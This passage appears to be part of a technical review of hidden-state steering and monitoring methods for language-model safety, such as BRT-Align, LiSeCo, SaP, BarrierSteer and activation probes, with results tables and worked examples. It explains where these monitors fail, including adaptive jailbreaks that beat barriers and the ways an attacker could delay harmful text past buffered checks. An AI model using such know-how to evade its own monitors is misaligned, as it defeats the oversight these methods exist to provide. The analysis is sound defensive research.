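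In the main test of RE-Control, GPT-4 compared each model's replies to 300 prompts with the replies human raters had preferred. Vicuna-7B won 57.6% of these comparisons without steering, 64.3% with a fixed push and 75.6% with RE-Control. For Falcon-7B, the figures were 42.3%, 52.6% and 58.0%. The next-best method on Vicuna, which scores partial replies during decoding, won 74.6%, or three prompts fewer. Adding an instruction to be helpful and harmless raised RE-Control's win rate to 80.3% on Vicuna and 62.6% on Falcon. A learned, state-dependent push therefore beat a fixed one, but the test measured general quality, not resistance to attacks.

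*Pref-CTRL* later did consistently better by training the value function on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It is still sensitive to the size and number of steps.

### BRT-Align predicts the lowest future score

BRT-Align, from *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, replaces the average with a minimum. At each token, Karnik and Bansal compute a score ℓ, which is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive according to a classifier trained on tweets. Failure means a score of zero or below. The value of a state is the lowest score from there to the end of the reply, and a network learns it from the recursion

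V(zₜ) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(zₜ) + γ · min(ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁))

V(z_T) = ℓ(z_T)

where z is the hidden state at layer 20 and γ, set to 0.99, is a discount factor.

Suppose a reply of four tokens has scores of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. Working backwards from the last token, the values are 0.1, −0.2, −0.195 and −0.189. The value at the first token is already negative, although its own score is 0.4. The discount limits how far ahead a drop can be detected. If the scores stay at 0.4 until a single drop to −0.2, the value turns negative only 40 tokens before the drop.

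Karnik and Bansal also trained a simpler version that learns to predict the final score ℓ(z_T) at every token. In the example, that score is 0.1, so the simpler version would miss the dip. The two versions probably differ less on real text, because the classifier scores the whole text so far and an earlier insult usually still lowers the final score.

BRT-Align leaves a state alone if V is above a threshold. Otherwise it samples random pushes from a ball of radius R and applies the one that leads to the highest V. Karnik and Bansal describe this as a minimal perturbation, but the method selects pushes by V alone, regardless of their length. If it samples evenly from the ball, nearly every push has a length close to R, because in the 1,536 dimensions of Qwen2-1.5B only about one five-millionth of the ball's volume lies more than 1% of the radius below the surface. A random direction in that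 space also typically has less than 3% of its length along any particular direction, so most of the push changes things unrelated to V. The radius was 100 for Qwen2, where the longest hidden state had a length of 80, and 120 for Falcon-7B, where the longest was 117.5, so a typical push would be longer than the state it was meant to adjust.

### What the predicted value means

The standard backward reachable tube contains the states from which no controller can avoid failure. Karnik and Bansal give that definition but compute the value V without any control and under greedy decoding. In the braking example, the margin falls below zero on the third step if nobody brakes, so their computation would put the starting state in the tube, even though braking easily prevents the failure. They write that harmful text is "inevitable" once V is zero or below, which is true only if nobody intervenes and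 the network's estimate is right. Their "worst case" is also the worst moment of a single greedy reply, not the worst reply the model might sample.

An uncontrolled value suits a monitor, which has to predict what will happen without intervention. Using it for steering is riskier, because the network learned from states that the model reached by itself, while BRT-Align uses it to compare states created by random pushes. BRT-Align may pick a push because V is wrong about the resulting state. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in robotics, where existing methods train the value network only on data gathered by a safety controller, so its values are inaccurate for the ordinary controller's actions. The paper also reports that the values existing methods learn in hidden-state space don't work as control barrier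 functions. This matters because Karnik and Bansal suggest using barrier functions to smooth BRT-Align's abrupt corrections.

### BRT-Align's results on five models

The first three results columns show how many steered replies were inoffensive, counting only prompts that led to offensive text without steering. The last two show the share of inoffensive replies over all prompts.

| Model | RE-Control | BRT-Align, simple | BRT-Align, recursive | All prompts, no steering | All prompts, recursive |
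|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 85% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 48% | 71% | 73% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 67% | 69% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 17% | 29% | 54% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 61% | 67% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

BRT-Align did better than RE-Control on every model. It also did better than SaP, except for the simple version on Falcon-7B. The recursion made a large difference only on Falcon.

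The figures for the selected prompts overstate the benefit. On gpt-oss-20b, RE-Control made 40% of the offensive replies inoffensive, yet the share of inoffensive replies over all prompts went from 98.1% to 98.0%. If the two tests are comparable, it must have made about as many replies offensive as it made inoffensive. When prompts are chosen because their replies were offensive, any disturbance to the model would appear to help some of them, because a different reply is likely to be less offensive. The figures for all prompts avoid this problem, although they come from a single training run. They show that BRT-Align clearly helped Qwen2, Llama2 and Ministral, but hardly changed gpt-oss-20b.

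Karnik and Bansal used the same tweet classifier to define failure, provide the training scores and evaluate the steered replies. If the classifier misses a kind of harm, the value function learns to miss it too, and the test counts the result as a success. Polite instructions for making a poison would probably pass. Adding a second judge that wasn't used in training would have been an easy improvement. In one published example, Llama2 replaced a passage about rape with a question about being in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm", which is inoffensive but not a sensible reply. Karnik and Bansal also chose the threshold and radius on the BeaverTails test set, one of their three evaluation datasets. They acknowledge that other kinds of harm and adaptive attacks remain untested.

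The comparison with RE-Control also provides little evidence about minima and averages. For this test, Karnik and Bansal trained RE-Control's value function to predict the final score, which under greedy decoding is the same target that the simple version of BRT-Align learns. Yet as a monitor on Llama2, RE-Control flagged almost none of the unsafe replies, while the simple version flagged 96%. The difference must come from how they were trained. RE-Control learns from its own predictions at the next token, whereas the simple version learns directly from the final scores. The recursive version also learns from its own predictions, but it starts from the simple version's trained weights.

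### How early is the warning?

Karnik and Bansal report the average position of the first token that each monitor flagged in replies it correctly predicted to be unsafe.

| Model | Simple version | Recursive version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 13.5 | 7.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.4 | 11.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.1 | 7.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.9 | 12.3 |

The paper concludes that the recursive version gives 7 to 10 tokens of warning. But its table reports only when the flag appeared, and the amount of warning also depends on when the offensive text begins. A flag at token 8 gives seven tokens of warning if the first offensive word is token 15, and none if it is token 5. The paper doesn't report where the offensive words occur, so readers can't check the claim from the published figures. Some of its examples do show a flag several words before an insult.

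A monitor can also warn earlier simply because it flags more replies. On Llama2, the recursive version caught 98.5% of the unsafe replies but also flagged 25% of the safe ones, compared with 16% for the simple version. About 14% of Llama2's replies to the BeaverTails test prompts were unsafe. At that rate, roughly three out of five alarms from the recursive version would be false. To compare warning times fairly, both monitors should be set to the same false alarm rate.

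*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later found useful signals even earlier, using the hidden states after a reply's first token to predict whether the finished reply would be harmful. On five datasets, its F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 64 to 79 out of 100 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 83 for Qwen3-8B. In most of these tests, it did better than text classifiers that could read the first ten tokens. Training on one dataset and testing on the other four lowered the average score to between 42 and 72, so a monitor trained on one kind of harm may not recognise another. The study also excluded replies on which three judges disagreed, which probably made the task easier.

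*AERIC* (2026) trains a monitor on the position where harm begins. A token gets a positive label only if harmful text starts within a short, fixed number of tokens, so the start of a long, innocent opening doesn't count as harmful. The monitor combines this forecast with two other scores, one for signs of a safe or supportive reply and one for drift towards an unsafe reply, relative to safe replies to the same prompt. The researchers set its threshold so that it stopped at most 10% of safe replies in a calibration set. At that threshold, it fired within 64 tokens on 64% of direct harmful requests to Qwen3-8B and 47% of those to Gemma-4-E4B. Across two sets of requests, it withheld an average of 24 to 42 tokens from the reader. These counts don't measure the warning time before harm begins, and the figures don't separate harmful answers from refusals. *AERIC* doesn't specify what a system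 should do after an alarm.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) suggests a simpler way to gain time, which is to hold back the first tokens until the monitor has checked them. With a moving buffer of ten tokens, a monitor that detects harm as it occurs protects the reader about as well as one that predicts it ten tokens ahead without a buffer. To continue the reply, the program would also have to delete the harmful tokens from the cache. According to the same paper, an attacker who knows when the checks happen could delay the harmful part by asking for a harmless preamble first.

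### A guardrail that learns to recover

For AI agents that act in the world, stopping isn't always safe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act causes the crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a monitor and a fallback controller together. Their system, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B that reads a text description of the situation. Leaving out the discount and the averaging over uncertain outcomes, it learns

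Q(z, a) = min(margin after action a, V at the next state)

V(z) = the largest Q(z, a) over all actions a

This is the controlled value from the braking example. BRT-Align's recursion has the same minimum but doesn't maximise over actions. ReGuard allows another agent's action if ReGuard's Q is positive for that action, and otherwise substitutes one with a high Q. It never changes the other agent's hidden states, so the same guardrail can work with different models.

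In the driving simulation, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. When ReGuard drove by itself, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with access to the exact state of the simulation reached the goal in 85.2%. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, reached it in 31.7%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in 39.5%. Today's models might do much better. ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's own fallback could not recover.

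Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. They paired it with a fallback controller that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Together they hardly improved the agents' success rate, because the monitor's warnings came too late to steer away. This result shows the braking problem in a system built from language models, and it is the clearest evidence here that looking one step ahead can be too little.

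The other two simulations provide weaker evidence. In the shopping task, an agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, two more than the unmodified 1B model. In the third task, ReGuard gave advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who listened only to urgent advice. But the researchers told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in advance, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver rather than its ability to find a safe action.

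Applying this method to harmful text would require a margin that measures real consequences. A driving simulator can calculate the distance to a wall, but nobody has one that calculates the damage a chatbot's reply causes. Pandya and colleagues list the need for reliable simulators as a limitation even for agents.

### Planning with the model as its own simulator

Model predictive control predicts several steps ahead for different inputs, applies the first step of the best plan and then plans again. A car's controller does this with an approximate model of the car. A language model's controller can use the language model itself, including its cache, to generate possible continuations without showing them to the user. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) plans over pieces of text in this way.

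*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* moves the planning to hidden states. Its method, AISP, adds random vectors to the last layer's output at every token and generates 32 complete replies. A reward model scores the replies, and AISP averages the random vectors, giving more weight to those that led to higher-scoring replies. It then samples new vectors around this average. Over 32 rounds, it generates 1,024 replies per prompt. Unlike ordinary predictive control, AISP plans the whole reply each time, because fixing the early tokens would make the candidates too similar.

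On one set of prompts for Llama-3-8B, AISP reached an average reward of −1.39, compared with −9.28 for RE-Control. Most of that gap comes from the number of attempts, since choosing the best of 1,024 ordinary replies scored −2.38. On another set, AISP scored −2.45 and the best of 1,024 scored −2.62.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, also optimise a separate push for every token by generating and scoring whole replies. But they measure the size of a push by how much it changes the next-token probabilities, not by its length. For a small push, this size is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the original probabilities, but the approximation becomes unreliable for large pushes. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, raising the first token's logit by 0.1 gives a size of about 0.0011,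 while raising the third's by the same amount gives about 0.0004. Raising all three equally gives zero, because the probabilities stay the same. This seems a better definition of a small correction than the straight-line distance in LiSeCo, at least at the last layer. The method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, with tasks covering human preferences and programming.

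*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* describes a linear control method that plans across layers, and says the method could also plan across tokens by treating sampling as a disturbance. Like the reward-based planners, the method pursues a goal without setting a safety limit that every plan must respect. A planner that writes complete drafts could easily add such a limit by running a text classifier on each draft and discarding those that fail, but the reader would have to wait for at least one whole draft before seeing the first word.

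## Does a safe hidden state mean safe text?

LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer check a hidden state, which the rest of the model then turns into words, whereas a planner that scores complete drafts checks the words the reader will see. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that controlling the hidden state also controls the text under one condition, which they admit rarely holds in practice.

### A condition that would be enough

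Let f be the probe at some layer, let G stand for everything the later layers do, and let a be a scorer that rates the resulting text. The condition is

f(x) = a(G(x)) for every vector x

If this is true for every vector, f and a(G) are the same function, so keeping the probe's score in range also keeps the text's score in range. The proof takes only a few lines, but the condition is very demanding. LiSeCo's probe depends only on a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, so the remaining layers and the text scorer together would have to depend only on that sum too. The condition must also hold for states that no text produces, and a controller creates such states.

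The formula also leaves out the step from vector to text. A text scorer takes text as input, but a forward pass ends in a vector, from which the model samples a single token. A complete condition would have to cover the sampling and all the tokens that follow.

LiSeCo's results show that a safe hidden state at a given layer does not guarantee safe text. If it did, correcting that layer would be enough to control the text. In the Spanish experiment, however, correcting a single layer was much less effective than correcting every layer from the eighth onwards.

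For safety, it is enough that the probe score is at least as high as the text score, f(x) ≥ a(G(x)), at every state the steered model reaches, because a low probe score then always means a low text score. The two scores don't have to be equal, since a probe can exaggerate the danger without compromising safety. Nobody can check this condition for every possible conversation either, but it shows that the dangerous errors are low probe scores on states that lead to harmful text.

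### A probe that reads the wrong coordinate

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and the text is harmful exactly when h₁ is positive. Suppose also that the two coordinates are always equal in states that come from real text. A probe that reads only h₂ then classifies every real text correctly.

Suppose the model reaches the state (1, 1), which leads to harmful text. The probe's constraint is h₂ ≤ 0, and the smallest correction moves the state to (1, 0). The constraint now holds, but h₁ is still 1 and the text is just as harmful. No test on real text could have revealed the problem, because real text never produces the state (1, 0).

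The table shows results for other weights. All three probes are perfectly accurate on real text, and each correction reduces the probe's score to zero.

| Weights on h₁ and h₂ | Score at (1, 1) | Corrected state | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | Harmful |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | (0.6, −0.2) | Harmful |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | (0, 0) | Harmless |

The middle probe works with a stricter limit. If the score has to fall to −6, the state moves to (0, −2) and the text becomes harmless. This may be why Michaelov and colleagues needed a limit as strict as 10⁻⁸ to switch languages. No limit is strict enough to make the text harmless with the probe that ignores h₁.

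The smallest correction changes only the parts of the hidden state that affect the probe's output. This preserves the rest of the text when the probe measures the harm itself, but it leaves the harm in place when the probe measures only something that accompanies it.

### From harm to label

A probe can only be as good as its labels, and in most of these experiments the labels come from another classifier. Cheng and Amo Alonso used the same RoBERTa model to label the training comments for their toxicity probes and to grade the steered text. Tran and colleagues likewise used the HarmBench classifier to label their training replies and to count successful attacks.

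As with BRT-Align, this arrangement hides the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses one harmful reply in ten, a probe that copies it perfectly lets those replies through, and the measured attack success rate is still zero. Language is easier to check than harm because the training sentences came with known languages and a reader can see at once whether a reply is in Spanish.

### From label to probe

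Even with perfect labels, a probe may learn a pattern that holds only in its training data. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, give the example of an internet forum where toxic posts tend to contain grammatical errors. A classifier trained on the forum can do well by detecting bad grammar. A language model writes grammatically, so the same classifier would miss its toxic text. If a hidden-state probe learned this pattern, the controller might correct the grammar of an insult without removing the insult.

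Zheng and colleagues argue that such shifts are unavoidable in controlled generation, because each user's prompt determines the kind of text the classifier must score. They studied classifiers that filter finished text, but probes are used on the same variety of prompts. To address the problem, they divide the training data into several "environments", such as Reddit posts and newspaper comments, and penalise a classifier for relying on patterns that don't hold in all of them.

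The model can change too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that stay the same while developers fine-tune the model underneath. A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose harmful texts score 1 and 2, harmless ones score −2 and −1, and the threshold is zero. If an update lowers every score by 3, the harmful texts score −2 and −1 and the harmless ones −5 and −4. The AUROC is still perfect, but the probe no longer flags anything. If the threshold were the boundary of a safe set, every harmful state in this example would now be inside the set.

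The study found that fine-tuning changed how often a fixed threshold flagged text, and that safety training changed this more than the same amount of general training did. So a developer may need to recalibrate a model's barriers after improving its safety training. The study also cites work on compressed models in which a probe's AUROC was preserved, but this did not ensure that the model still refused harmful requests.

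*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes also perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. BarrierSteer and SaP were trained on replies to single prompts, so their accuracy in long conversations is unknown.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a model mixes up which fact belongs to which person or thing in its input. The researchers trained each probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting material. On all six models, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.100 on average. The probe's advantage was weakest to begin with on OLMoE-1B-7B, where it also fell below zero in one result. The task has a definite right answer, so it is probably easier to learn than harm.

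### From real states to corrected ones

Researchers measure a probe's accuracy on states the model reached by itself, but the controller uses the probe on states it has altered, where that accuracy may not hold. In a relevant test, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network with about as many parameters as SaP to classify hidden states as safe or unsafe, then used it in place of the polytope in SaP's steering procedure. The attack success rates are averages over the eight standard attacks.

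| Model | Accuracy: polytope | Accuracy: network | Attack success: no defence | Polytope | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 7.0% | 0.05% | 5.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 50.2% | 1.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 18.5% | 0.8% | 5.9% |

On all three models, the network was a better classifier than the polytope but a worse defence. On Ministral, it raised the success rate of one attack from 48% to 74%. A second network with five extra layers was about as accurate as the polytope and did no better as a defence on average.

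One possible explanation, as in the two-coordinate example, is that the easiest way for gradient descent to change the network's classification may be to move the hidden state in a direction that later layers hardly use. Another is that the settings suited the polytope better. The steering procedure weighs the classifier's score against the distance moved, and a network trained with a different loss may produce scores on a different scale. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

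Chen and colleagues conclude that a good defence needs a better geometric model of the hidden states. But BarrierSteer, whose barriers are also neural networks, later defended better than a retrained SaP. The polytope was also much better than the network against standard attacks, but it had no overall advantage against the adaptive attack. That attack succeeded against the network 0% of the time on Llama2, 16% on Ministral and 100% on Qwen2, compared with 2%, 14% and 100% against the polytope. The finding that classification accuracy is a poor guide to how well a correction will work still holds.

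Corrections based on a probe can affect the model's output. *Legible Failures* pushed the hidden state towards the probe's answer whenever that answer differed from the model's own. This raised accuracy on all eight models tested, as measured on the final answers and not just the hidden states.

### From one layer to the next token

Even if the probe correctly classifies the corrected state as safe, later layers still process that state and also use the keys and values of earlier tokens. Those layers and decoding can produce unsafe text from a state that looked safe. Tran and colleagues call this remaining risk a "latent–semantic safety gap".

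LiSeCo's results are the most direct measurement of this gap. In the test with narrow ranges, where the hidden states always landed in the requested range, Cheng and Amo Alonso measured the share of replies that a text classifier rated toxic or negative. Lowering the requested value steadily reduced this share in every model and task, but the share did not match the requested value. Only the language task covered the full range from none to all.

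Language was the easiest property to control, followed by sentiment and then toxicity. The labels don't explain this order, because language and toxicity both had labels that were close to yes or no.

An operator could still adjust the threshold by measuring how toxic the text is at several settings and choosing one that is good enough. But the threshold could not be read as a probability of toxic text, so a limit of 0.01 would not mean a 1% chance.

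Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested prompts that differed from the training data. They trained the language probes on sentences from news articles, travel guides and textbooks, then tried to switch the model from English to Spanish on 100 poems, 100 excerpts from European Parliament proceedings and 100 pieces of code. The table shows the average probability that the output was Spanish, according to a text classifier.

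| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Parliament | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Code | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

The formula puts the hidden state on the Spanish side of the probe for any prompt, so the guarantee held equally in the top and bottom rows. Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead of Spanish, which an English–Spanish probe doesn't rule out. The figures for code may understate the method's success, because programming languages use English keywords and the classifier has to judge mixed text. Llama and Mistral, for example, wrote code comments in Spanish when steered.

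These results are encouraging for two models and poor for the third, and the property tested is much easier to define than harm. An operator could not have told from the guarantee alone which models would do well.

### From one token to the whole reply

A reader sees a complete reply, and a small error rate per token can add up. Suppose that at 1% of tokens, the controller accepts a state that leads to harmful text. If these misses were independent, the chance of at least one in a reply of 200 tokens would be

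1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An error rate that sounds low would then affect most replies.

But the misses aren't independent. Every token in a reply follows the same prompt and draws on the same cache, so a probe that gets the subject wrong at one token will probably get it wrong at the next. SaP and BarrierSteer also copy one label to all the tokens of a reply, which trains the classifier to label them alike. In the extreme case, the probe misses every token in 1% of replies and none in the other 99%. The miss rate per token is still 1%, but only 1% of replies contain a miss. If the misses were spread evenly, every 200-token reply would contain two.

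The miss rate per token is a poor guide to the miss rate per reply. Adding up the risks for each token gives an upper limit on the risk for the whole reply, whether or not the misses are independent. To keep that limit at or below 1% for a 200-token reply, the average rate per token would have to be at most 1%/200, or 0.005%. No experiment on these methods has measured a rate that low.

A miss at one token doesn't always produce harm, since the next correction may steer the sentence back to safe text. But if the misses are concentrated in 1% of prompts, an attacker will look for those prompts, and the average miss rate for ordinary users won't reflect that risk.

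### Results under adaptive attack

BarrierSteer kept the average success rate of the nine standard attacks at or below 1.28% on all four models. Tran and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack against each defended model, and kept this attack out of the training data.

| Model | No defence | BarrierSteer, main results | BarrierSteer, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 53% | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 74% | 19.6% | 61.3% |
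| Qwen2-1.5B | 62% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 72% | 1.6% | 18.7% |

The last column shows α = 0.01, the stated setting for the main results, but the main results for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 match α = 0.1. At 0.01, the defence is much weaker on Ministral and Llama2 and doesn't help on Gemma.

No standard attack succeeded on Gemma in the main test, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points between training runs. Pushing harder by raising α did not reliably lower this rate. Across seven values of α from 0.001 to 1, the average ranged from 53% to 73% with no clear trend. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 0.3 cut the success rate from 24.8% to 1.3%, but made the model considerably less useful.

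Tran and colleagues don't report the barrier values during the successful attacks, so it's unclear whether the barriers failed to flag the harmful states or flagged them but made corrections that didn't change the text enough. For SaP on Qwen2, replacing every flagged token with "Sorry" suggested that detection was the main problem, but there is no equivalent test for BarrierSteer on Gemma.

On Llama2, the Self-Reminder prompt, a competing defence, held the adaptive attack's success rate to 2%, nearly the same as BarrierSteer did. On Ministral, the prompt had no effect, leaving the rate at 74%, while BarrierSteer reduced it substantially. BarrierSteer therefore offers real protection on some models, but its performance on standard attacks doesn't predict which ones.

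Tran and colleagues list attacks that account for both the prompt and the steering response as future work. Their figures are therefore closer to a lower limit than an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Hidden-state monitors in production

Developers of large commercial models also use hidden states for safety, but mainly to detect harmful exchanges. A monitor that only flags or blocks text doesn't change the hidden states, so it doesn't have to judge corrected states accurately or depend on how later layers respond to a change.

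In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained linear probes on the combined hidden states of all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers built from whole language models, including one based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

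The probe's mistakes also tended to overlap less with those classifiers' mistakes than two such classifiers' mistakes did with each other, which makes the probe useful alongside them. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, and 10% do when they miss exactly the same attacks. The real figure lies between these, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that combining a probe with an external classifier improved robustness and reduced costs.

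A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation probes detected harm better than three general-purpose language models used as monitors (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini) and two specialised guard models. Newer language models would make stronger monitors.

These results are good evidence that hidden states contain useful information about harm, even in large models, but much weaker evidence about steering. In the two-coordinate example, the probe that uses only h₂ would monitor real text perfectly but be useless as a controller.

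### Guarantees measured on the text

A different kind of guarantee starts from the finished replies and treats the model, the controller and the sampling as one black box. Suppose an operator draws n prompts at random from real traffic, lets the steered model answer them, and has a judge count the harmful replies. If the judge finds none, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

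1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

BarrierSteer's test used 80 held-out prompts, so a perfect score only rules out failure rates above 3.7% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

Conformal methods use a similar sample to choose the threshold as well. In conformal risk control, the operator tries thresholds from the strictest to the loosest and keeps the loosest one for which

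(harmful replies + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the target rate

The chance that the next reply is harmful is then at most the target. With 999 prompts and a target of 1%, the operator can accept up to nine harmful replies. With 80 prompts, the bound is 1/81, or about 1.2%, even if none of the replies is harmful, so the sample is too small for that target.

The proof assumes that the next prompt comes from the same source as the sample, and that a stricter threshold never turns a harmless reply into a harmful one. A monitor that blocks text meets the second assumption, because a stricter threshold only blocks more. Steering might not, because stronger steering produces a different reply, which could occasionally be worse. LiSeCo's toxicity falls on average as the limit tightens, but the proof needs the second assumption to hold for every prompt. An operator of a steering method can avoid this problem by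 choosing the threshold on one sample and applying the simpler bound to a fresh one.

Because the judge reads complete replies, the bound accounts for how the errors of individual tokens combine and whether the later layers respond to the correction, even if neither is known. It doesn't account for the judge's own mistakes, and it holds only on average over traffic like that in the sample. An attacker who searches for the worst prompts produces different traffic, so the bound no longer applies. Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold as errors are found, which helps when conditions drift, but someone has to notice the errors first.

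LiSeCo's formula works for every hidden state, including those an attacker produces, but it covers only the probe's score. A statistical bound covers the text itself, though only for prompts like those in the sample. An operator could reasonably want both. The LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer experiments report average success rates and their spread, but no statistical bound on the text.

### The case for a conditional guarantee

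Tran and colleagues accept that BarrierSteer offers no worst-case guarantee for text. They argue that a finite set of examples can't certify every possible reply, so a perfect barrier isn't a realistic standard for any method that learns from data. Their guarantee depends on how well the learned barriers capture harm, and they present evidence that the barriers do this well enough to stop most attacks.

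This is a reasonable position, and a conditional guarantee has a practical benefit that an ordinary steering vector lacks. If a controller always meets its constraint, a harmful reply can't result from a push that was too weak to reach the boundary. Either the boundary is in the wrong place or the text doesn't follow from the state as expected, and an engineer can investigate each possibility. Cheng and Amo Alonso propose using LiSeCo this way, to test whether a model uses the direction that a probe has found. In the last-layer result of the Spanish experiment, for example, the state satisfied the probe but most replies were not in Spanish.

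The argument is strongest for LiSeCo because its corrections always put the hidden state on the permitted side. BarrierSteer's single step may stop short of the safe set, and SaP treats its constraints as penalties, so with either method the correction may have been too weak.

The barrier also has to correctly classify the states that the controller creates, and testing that requires reading the text those states produce. Tran and colleagues cite the success of hidden-state classifiers in production as support, but those classifiers don't provide such a test.

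## What do the corrections cost in fluency, usefulness and refusals?

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate is a good result only if the model stays useful. LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer move the hidden state as little as possible to preserve usefulness, on the assumption that a small move changes the text only a little.

### Short pushes and large changes

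Later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions of the hidden state and barely to changes in others, so the size of a correction is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, both starting at zero, and the model is choosing between two harmless words, "cat" and "dog". The logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog" is 10h₁ + 0.1h₂, so each word starts with a probability of 50%. The safety probe's score is h₁ + h₂, and the correction has to lower it by 1.

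| Correction | Length | Probability of "cat" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0.6% |
| (0, −1) | 1.00 | 47.5% |

Both corrections satisfy the probe. LiSeCo would choose the first because it is shorter, and would nearly rule out "cat" for no safety reason.

A controller could avoid this by charging more for movement in sensitive directions. Instead of ‖θ‖², it would minimise θᵀMθ, where the matrix M sets the price of each direction. The correction then becomes

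θ = (s_max − W·x) / (WᵀM⁻¹W) · M⁻¹W

If every direction has the same weight, this is LiSeCo's formula. If h₁ has 100 times the weight of h₂, the push is about (−0.01, −0.99), and "cat" keeps a probability of 45%. Entesari and colleagues do something similar at the last layer, where they measure the size of a correction by how much it changes the logits. At a middle layer, M would have to summarise the effect of all the later layers, and it would differ from token to token.

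If later layers ignore a push, the text stays the same, including any harm in it. The right M would penalize changes unrelated to harm heavily and changes to the harm itself lightly, but a designer who could separate the two that well would have little need for the probe.

The size of a change in next-token probabilities is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Moving all the probability from "big" to "large" changes the probabilities a lot but barely affects the sentence. A few extra percentage points for "not" after "These mushrooms are" could reverse the advice, and the rest of the reply would follow from it.

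### What the usual tests miss

Perplexity is the most common measure of fluency. A second language model assigns each token in the text a probability p, and the perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. If every token gets a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Cheng and Amo Alonso used Qwen-2.5-3B as the second model because language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from models in their own family.

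Low perplexity means that text is predictable, which is not always good. In one example, Llama-3-8B without any steering writes three times in a row about a football player banned for life for biting an opponent. The repetitions are easy to predict, so they lower the perplexity. A stock refusal is easy to predict too. Text that changes the subject or makes a false statement can also have low perplexity if the sentences are smooth.

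Karnik and Bansal measured the embedding similarity between prompts and replies, which is based on the angle between vectors representing the two texts, and found that BRT-Align lowered it. Its replies may have gone off topic, but part of the drop could be intended, since a reply that goes along with an offensive prompt will often resemble the prompt more than one that doesn't.

The other common tests measure abilities or refusals. MMLU's exam questions need only a one-letter answer, so a model can score well even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. GSM8K requires several steps of arithmetic, and one bad token can make the answer wrong, but the score also depends on whether the grading program finds the final answer. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. It counts refusals, so an incoherent reply may pass.

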